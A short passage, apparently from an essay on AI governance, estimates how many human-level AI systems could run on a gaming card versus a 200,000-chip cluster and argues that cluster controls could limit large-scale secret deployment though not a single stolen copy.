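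Limits on large clusters could still restrict how many human-level systems run at once. If each system needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a gaming card could run about one and the cluster of 200,000 chips could run two million. Controlling the cluster wouldn't stop a criminal from running one stolen copy, but it could stop a company from secretly putting two million to work.
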